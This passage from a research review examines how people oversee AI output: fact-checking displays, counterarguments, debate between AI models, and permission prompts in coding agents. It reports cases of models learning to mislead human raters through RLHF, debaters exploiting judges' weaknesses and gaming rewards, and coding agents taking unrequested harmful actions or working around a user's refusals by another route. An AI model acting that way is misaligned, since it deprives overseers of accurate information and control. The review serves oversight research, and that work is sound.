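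The benefit of quotations is less certain. The p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the group that had no help. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 19%. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the verdict with confidence and the two opposed outputs. In the test with bonuses, workers with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

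It is also unclear whether showing a verdict alone is safer than showing it with a confidence figure. The odds ratio for the verdict with confidence was 0.70, which was just significant, but another display had a nearly identical odds ratio of about 0.71 and did not reach significance.

The confidence figure didn't protect workers from the AI's errors, even though it was low for all 280 sentences. Because it was always low, it gave workers little help in deciding which verdicts to reject.

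### Practised workers stopped benefiting

Jain and colleagues got their best combined result, 91.3%, by sending the doubtful sentences to workers who had search results and quotations. This was significantly better than using the AI alone (87.7%) or sending the doubtful sentences to people without help (89.3%).

Part of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from experience. If people rated the same 280 sentences, a combined accuracy of 91.3% means their majority vote was right on about 85% of them, far above the 73.3% that individuals shown quotations had scored. Voting accounts for some of the difference, but anyone who had taken part before could also join this experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have raised the score.

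A later round gives a fairer comparison because experienced workers were available to every group. In that round, unassisted workers judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier workers did with quotations.

| What people saw on doubtful sentences | Accuracy of people and AI combined |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
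| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest display reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The workers may have learned to find good evidence themselves, or the better ones may have been more likely to return. Either way, people who check AI output for a living are probably more like the workers in this last round than those in the first.

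### Sources with and without an explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also separated evidence from explanation, but always showed the AI's answer. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

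| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with answers whether they were right or wrong, while sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers, much as adding reasoning and verdicts to quotations did in the DeepMind experiment.

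Sources alone would therefore produce higher accuracy than an explanation alone if the AI were wrong more than about a quarter of the time, and higher accuracy than sources and an explanation together if it were wrong more than about 43% of the time. Below those error rates, the explanations would raise accuracy, but people would miss more of the AI's errors.

People agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so much of the agreement with wrong answers may reflect beliefs people already held.

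Sources helped, which is somewhat surprising because people opened them in only about 26% of cases and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The links were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. In a smaller study, a researcher watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and they checked sources in about 64% of cases, so online experiments may understate how often people check when someone is watching.

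*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests that explanations may discourage checking because they make an answer feel complete. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 27.6% of people wrote a follow-up question if the answer came with an explanation, compared with 65.3% if it didn't.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions occurred by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions could account for some of the difference.

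### Routing by confidence on other tasks

Jain also led two follow-up studies, which found much less benefit from routing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined online workers with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of questions and the best combination on 69.3%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

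One reason is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Another is that the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In one of those tasks, spotting a hidden agenda in a conversation, people slightly outperformed the AI (83.3% versus 81.7%), but routing by confidence could not reliably pick out the cases where they were needed.

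In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI on 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. A majority vote of three workers was right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer when either had it, would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone.

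Shi and colleagues also tested a display with three possible answers and a short argument for each. To avoid favouring the AI's first choice, they shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence. Workers still answered correctly on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. On two of the tasks, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. So the order of the list can't be the only reason radiologists did badly with lists of diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

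Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they are less reliable than a randomised experiment. The assistant had no web search, which probably made its suggestions worse on factual questions. Shi and colleagues call evidence without a verdict a promising starting point, but neither follow-up tested it.

### Evidence that the AI selected

The DeepMind task suited this kind of display unusually well because most of the claims were short and a quotation from a reliable website could settle many of them. In other oversight tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or deciding whether a coding agent should delete a file, no website states the answer. The scoring also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, although an overseer who admits this and passes the case to an expert may prevent an error.

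A quotation can be genuine and still mislead if the AI has left out better evidence on the other side. The researchers took the runs that agreed with the AI's majority verdict and showed workers output from the one scored highest by a second model trained on people's preferences. So when the verdict was wrong, workers saw quotations from a run that had reached the wrong conclusion. Their accuracy did not fall, which is encouraging, but this AI had learned to look for evidence on both sides, and the workers could search for themselves. An AI that had learned to win approval might select its quotations differently.

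Overseers can't easily avoid this problem by reading the unselected evidence. Workers who saw only the search results took the longest of any group and were hardly more accurate than those without help. Selecting the evidence seems to have helped, although the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. But an overseer can't check the selection without repeating much of the search.

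People may also judge selected evidence by superficial signs. Warren and colleagues left out source names in their fact-checking experiment, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Others said they found it hard to trust evidence without knowing its source.

The question overseers have to answer may also affect how much attention they pay to the evidence. In early trial sessions with only five people, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reliance on the AI, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. People then paid more attention to the AI. The DeepMind workers also had to judge the sentence itself, which may be one reason they made good use of the quotations.

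One possible safeguard against selective evidence is to have the AI search for the best case on each side. Jain and colleagues' two opposed outputs came close to this, but they included full reasoning and verdicts, and workers had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest display. The AI had not been trained to argue for both verdicts either. Workers did not follow its mistakes more often than people without help, but they also failed to benefit when it was right. The researchers did not test quotations for each side without the arguments, which would have shown whether the problem was the opposing evidence or the amount of text around it. (Debates in which the two sides answer each other over several turns are a separate design.)

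## Opposing arguments and debates shown to human judges

An overseer who sees only reasons to accept the AI's answer has to think of the objections herself. A display can supply some of them. In the chest-pain example, the system could present counterevidence in any of these forms:

- a counter-explanation: the system diagnoses condition A, but adds that the patient's blood test result would be unusual in A
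- a neutral list: the system gives no diagnosis, but sets out the findings for and against A, B and E
- a debate: one AI argues for A and another for E, each answers the other, and the doctor decides who is right

The doctor can use a counter-explanation to see what to check, but it may also lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis. A neutral list gives her no answer to copy, but it takes longer to use and still depends on which evidence the AI chooses. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but the doctor may agree with the more persuasive side even if it is wrong.

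### Arguments for and against the same claim

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. One group of workers read its verdict with an explanation. Another read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, without being told which ChatGPT favoured. A third group read ten Wikipedia passages.

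| Workers' accuracy | No help | Wikipedia passages | One explanation | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% |
| When ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% |

Compared with a single explanation, seeing both sides made people much better at judging the claims ChatGPT got wrong (p = 0.009) but worse at judging the ones it got right (p = 0.008). Overall accuracy works out to roughly 69% with both sides and 74% with one explanation. People with no help judged 49% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong correctly, so the gain on those claims came mostly from removing the harm done by the single explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so these figures are imprecise.

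The most common reason workers gave for their choice, in 41.8% of comments, was that one side seemed more convincing. One wrote that the supporting argument "seems like it's trying too hard to make the claim true". In another 26.9%, workers noted that both explanations supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. This failure was a useful clue, but workers would not get it from a model that can argue well for anything.

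One false claim stated that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting explanation repeated that he ranks third, and the opposing one gave the correct rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, so a reader who didn't look it up had no way to tell which number ChatGPT had invented. The Wikipedia passages protected people from ChatGPT's errors about as well as the opposed explanations did, but workers who read them took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation. (The two opposed outputs in the DeepMind experiment did not improve accuracy either.)

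### False balance

Giving both sides equal space does more harm as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 2,000 claims, and people respond to its explanations as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

| | One explanation | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the AI is right (of 1,900) | 1,653 | 1,387 |
| People right when the AI is wrong (of 100) | 35 | 56 |
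| People right overall | 1,688 (84.4%) | 1,443 (72.2%) |

Showing both sides catches 21 more errors, but people also reject 266 more correct answers. This tradeoff would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than about 12.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. Showing both sides improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. People would probably trust a 95% accurate AI more than they trusted ChatGPT, so the real loss might be smaller.

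Two columns of equal length suggest that the two answers are about equally likely, when the odds are actually 19 to 1 in the AI's favour. How far a counterargument should change those odds depends on how much more often one that good turns up when the AI is wrong:

odds that the AI is wrong, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a counterargument if the AI is wrong ÷ chance of it if the AI is right)

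If a counterargument is five times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right, seeing one raises the chance of error from 5% to 21% (odds of 1:19 to 5:19). The AI is still more likely to be right than wrong, but checking its answer is now worth about four times as much to the overseer. Rejecting the answer would be the better bet only if the counterargument were more than 19 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong.

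If a model writes a counterargument for every answer, the existence of one is no evidence that the answer is wrong. The overseer has to judge how good the counterargument is, which may be as hard as judging the original answer. When a system objects only after finding a specific problem, she has reason to doubt the answer even before reading the objection.

### Miller's "evaluative AI"

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI systems stop recommending answers for some decisions. He compares a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

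Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. His example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to the three most likely and lets the doctor explore each one. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Unlike the ranked lists of diagnoses that misled radiologists, the system doesn't mark one option as the favourite, and it shows evidence against every option. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes the purpose as helping people to criticise and refine their own judgement.

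Miller's main argument is that experts already work this way. They use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence on each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

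Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach probably takes more mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore the options, which would exclude a lot of routine oversight.

#### Tests of the proposal

Miller helped to run the first controlled test. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. To measure how strongly a feature supports a price range, the researchers used its weight of evidence:

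weight = log (chance of the feature if the house is in that range ÷ chance of it if the house is not)

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 10% of other houses. Good construction then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "high". If 5% of high-priced houses lack central air conditioning, compared with 20% of others, its absence has a weight of about −1.4, and the two features cancel out.

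One group saw the AI's choice and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not which price range it referred to. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three ranges, with no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
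| Chose a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence on all three ranges reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and increased underreliance by about 7, and people took no longer. That is a net benefit when the AI is wrong half the time, but by these figures the recommendation would produce more right answers if the AI were wrong less than about 24% of the time. This threshold assumes that everyone who avoided the AI's wrong choice picked the right answer from the other two, so the true threshold is probably higher. The experiment also had no unaided group, so some of the agreement with the AI's wrong answers may have been coincidence.

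The evidence was also less neutral than it looked. Because the three price ranges were equally common in the data, adding up the weights for each range and taking the highest total gives the AI's answer. Anyone who weighed the evidence as displayed would therefore repeat the AI's mistakes. For one expensive house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, there was strong evidence against "high", and every participant wrongly chose "medium".

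Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got less encouraging results with 375 people in Germany. Each participant used 20 facts about each of four individuals to estimate the chance that the individual earned more than the median income. The table shows participants' Brier scores, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the individual earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

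| | No AI | AI's estimate | Evidence for and against | Both | Evidence on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.230 |
| Seconds per person judged | 41 | 41 | 56 | 57 | 52 |

The last group's setup was closest to Miller's proposal, because participants chose when to open the evidence. This group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence for all four individuals, even though they could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates.

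Kornowicz did not measure overreliance, so a reduction like the one Le and colleagues found could have gone unnoticed. Each person also made only four estimates, and the AI (0.178) was only slightly better than people working alone, which left little room for any display to help. Neither experiment tested experts making important decisions in their own field, which is the use Miller had in mind.

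### Counterarguments for people who trust the AI most

One way to limit false balance is to show counterarguments only to people who seem too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

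Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system added an argument for the AI's answer when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table shows the range of effects across three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and medical diagnosis.

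| | Supporting argument at low trust | Counterargument at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Underreliance cut by 13–31% | Overreliance cut by 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Cut by 9–38% | Cut by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Improved by 10–19% | Improved by 8–20% |

Total inappropriate reliance is the overreliance rate plus the underreliance rate, so someone who accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones would score 70%. The study's headline 38% reduction in this total came from showing supporting arguments to people with low trust. Counterarguments reduced it by at most 36%.

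Showing counterarguments with every answer helped less. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop evaluating counterarguments closely when they always appear, which would resemble what happens with drug alerts.

When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced overreliance, even though it gave them no new information. Some of the benefit of supporting arguments may have come from a similar delay, because people who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking had little effect.

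Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model, Llama 3.1. The model answered each question ten times. The system showed a counterargument only when these answers disagreed, and took it from an attempt that had reached the other answer. When trust was high, overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

These results come from groups of only 20 or 30 people, and the comparisons are not fully randomised. Each explanation could change a person's later trust, so the moments of high trust in one group may not be comparable with those in another. The method also depends on estimating how much people trust the AI. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's past interactions, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings people gave. Unlike these participants, most overseers don't learn the right answer after every case, so their trust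 may change differently.

High trust was a mistake in these experiments because the AI was right only 64% to 71% of the time, about as often as participants working alone. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a trust rating of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable, and counterarguments would then cause the losses described above. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust is less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

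### Debates before human judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal is based on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything an informed opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If one AI argued that Joe Torre ranks third, the other could quote the list of managers by number of wins. The paired explanations that Si and colleagues tested did not allow such rebuttals, because neither explanation responded to the other.

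Early experiments found that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy. But when Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, judges answered correctly more often after debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting useful passages, and an overseer who can read all the evidence may gain less.

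*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges, without hiding any text from them. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who believed that no such aircraft had ever flown would tend to choose the false statement. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

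| | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant but modest in absolute terms. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with guessing (95% confidence interval roughly 47% to 68%). The judges also started well below 50%, perhaps partly by bad luck, in which case some would have improved just by guessing again. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who heard from a single AI (p ≈ 0.24, calculated from the implied counts).

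Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related topics, but their results are consistent with both complete carry-over and none. Judges read a debate on one question and then answered another, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The researchers point out that it was close to the accuracy of judges who answered the question they had seen debated, but the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 percentage points.

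Voting gave a larger gain than debate with a single judge, but the researchers calculated this by regrouping answers they had already collected, so it is not independent confirmation. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were about 28% of the total. An organisation could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a second look.

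### Persuasion and truth

The main objection to debate is that a judge may reward the more persuasive side even when it is wrong. Training can make this worse. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and a wrong answer that convinces the rater gets the same reward as a right one. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and raters approve all the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 20 of them, the approval rate rises from 80% to 90%. The model appears to have improved, but it still gives 30 wrong answers, and raters now catch only 10 of them instead of 20.

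Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. An explanation written by a model that has learned to win approval is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

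Defenders of debate reply that neither situation includes an informed opponent. The evidence on whether an opponent makes lying harder is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), language models debated moral and other subjective questions before an AI judge. The models won more often when they argued for positions they had consistently taken beforehand, which fits the idea that sincere arguments have an advantage. But another AI that compared the arguments directly rated those against the model's own position as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker also had a significant advantage unrelated to being right.

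Training models through debate has also had mixed results. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues cites one experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It cites another in which models trained through debate gamed their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help a judge: the critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge must check what the critic says. Their judges were AI models, which had to decide whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. The critic, another copy of the stronger model, read each solution and said whether it agreed. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted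 fewer wrong solutions. Both conditions held in those three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them.

These conditions are only a plausible hypothesis because they are based on five pairings, and human judges may behave differently. But they fit the Joe Torre case, where readers had two conflicting numbers and no easy way to check either. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An overseer might therefore get most of the value of a debate by reading one good objection. The critic could agree with the solution, so its disagreement was informative in a way that a required counterargument is not.

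### Reducing a dispute to something a judge can check

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose having the two AIs work out why they disagree instead of trying to win. The procedure borrows from human mediation:

1. Two AIs answer a question independently and disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
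3. Each reconsiders, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

If two AIs disagreed about Joe Torre, the answer would depend on his rank, a single number that a person could look up. A dispute about a diagnosis might depend on whether a cyst has a calcified wall, which a radiologist can see on the scan.

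The published test does not show whether people would do this, because the judges were weak AI models. On difficult exam questions, they were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with debate. The test included only questions that exactly one of the two AIs had initially got right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. A judge who always sided with the generally stronger AI would have scored 64.6%, more than the judges scored with either method.

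The judges also contributed very little. The AIs agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their joint answer 605 times out of 607, whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on the result. They also assume that both AIs are trying to find the truth, so the procedure doesn't protect against a dishonest model. The crux would be most useful to a human overseer if the AIs had to report it even after agreeing, so that she could check it herself.

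## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A developer supervising a coding agent usually has much less information than the judges in the debate experiments, who read arguments for both answers. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands on the developer's computer, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. One example is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

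*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer told Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and then searched the file for both words. The code's only effect was to change one word, but the developer had to read the code to work that out. One possible answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", where "sed -i" is the command that edits the file. A developer who chose it would also be approving later edits to other files.

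### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as doctors do with drug alerts. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

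A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The rate also excludes actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have turned off prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Testing whether users read the remaining prompts requires showing them a dangerous command.

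### The swapped prompt

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text was different.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals give the full overlap:

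| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the automated check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

A second reviewer is most useful if she catches what the first one misses, but the testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01, calculated from the table). Presumably some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and AI. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the mistakes were independent, predicts that about 100 commands would get past both, but 110 did.

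Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the sustained fall in appropriate responses that Ray and colleagues proposed as a measure of alert fatigue. However, Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly had seen more prompts by then, some of the fall reflects differences between testers. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

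A better explanation for those early approvals may be that the testers had nothing at stake, since the code was not theirs. People in the maze experiments also accepted more wrong answers when less money was at stake. Developers might do better on their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change, because it reported the study in the same announcement in which it made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The announcement omitted how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that moderate flaws in the design would not reverse it.

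Anthropic's data on real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the tester study unless people pay much more attention when they know the stakes are high.

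### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

A developer sees a plan once or a few times per task but may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. The plan is in ordinary prose, and she is the best judge of whether it matches what she wants. A bad plan could waste an hour of work, and she can usually fix it with a sentence or two. A command is harder to read, and refusing it stalls a task she wants finished.

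People can reject a sensible plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, though, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how often they catch errors. Plans are also probably unsuitable far more often than commands are dangerous. The 3% rejection rate for commands could therefore come from equally careful reading, but the tester study makes that unlikely.

Reading an agent's plan may make developers pay less attention to its commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who has approved "clean up the old test files" may not notice that a deletion command covers the wrong folder, because the command looks like part of the plan.

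Developers also seem to treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate jobs. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. For safety, actions need closer review than code, because faulty code can be reviewed later but a deletion takes effect immediately. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but worry didn't help much, and those who knew of more incidents were no more careful. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

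### What the prompts leave out

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If nearly half of developers really read requests carefully, it is surprising that so few of Anthropic's testers, though a different group, refused a clearly dangerous one.

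About 77% of the developers say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% say they do so when a request is unexpected. They can still miss dangerous requests, which often don't look dangerous because the prompt shows the command and not what it will do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Zhong and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell normally interprets that character as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

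Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering both actual harm and weaknesses that could cause it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports involved both). People seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so these numbers don't measure how often such failures happen. But they suggest that the two problems reinforce each other, since prompts that users can't interpret give them a reason to turn prompts off.

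Developers also care whether an action can be undone, but prompts rarely show this. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether a change is reversible and how to recover from it, and asking for extra confirmation only when the change is irreversible. They also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. One developer refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. A prompt could let people choose between refusing one command and ruling out the whole approach.

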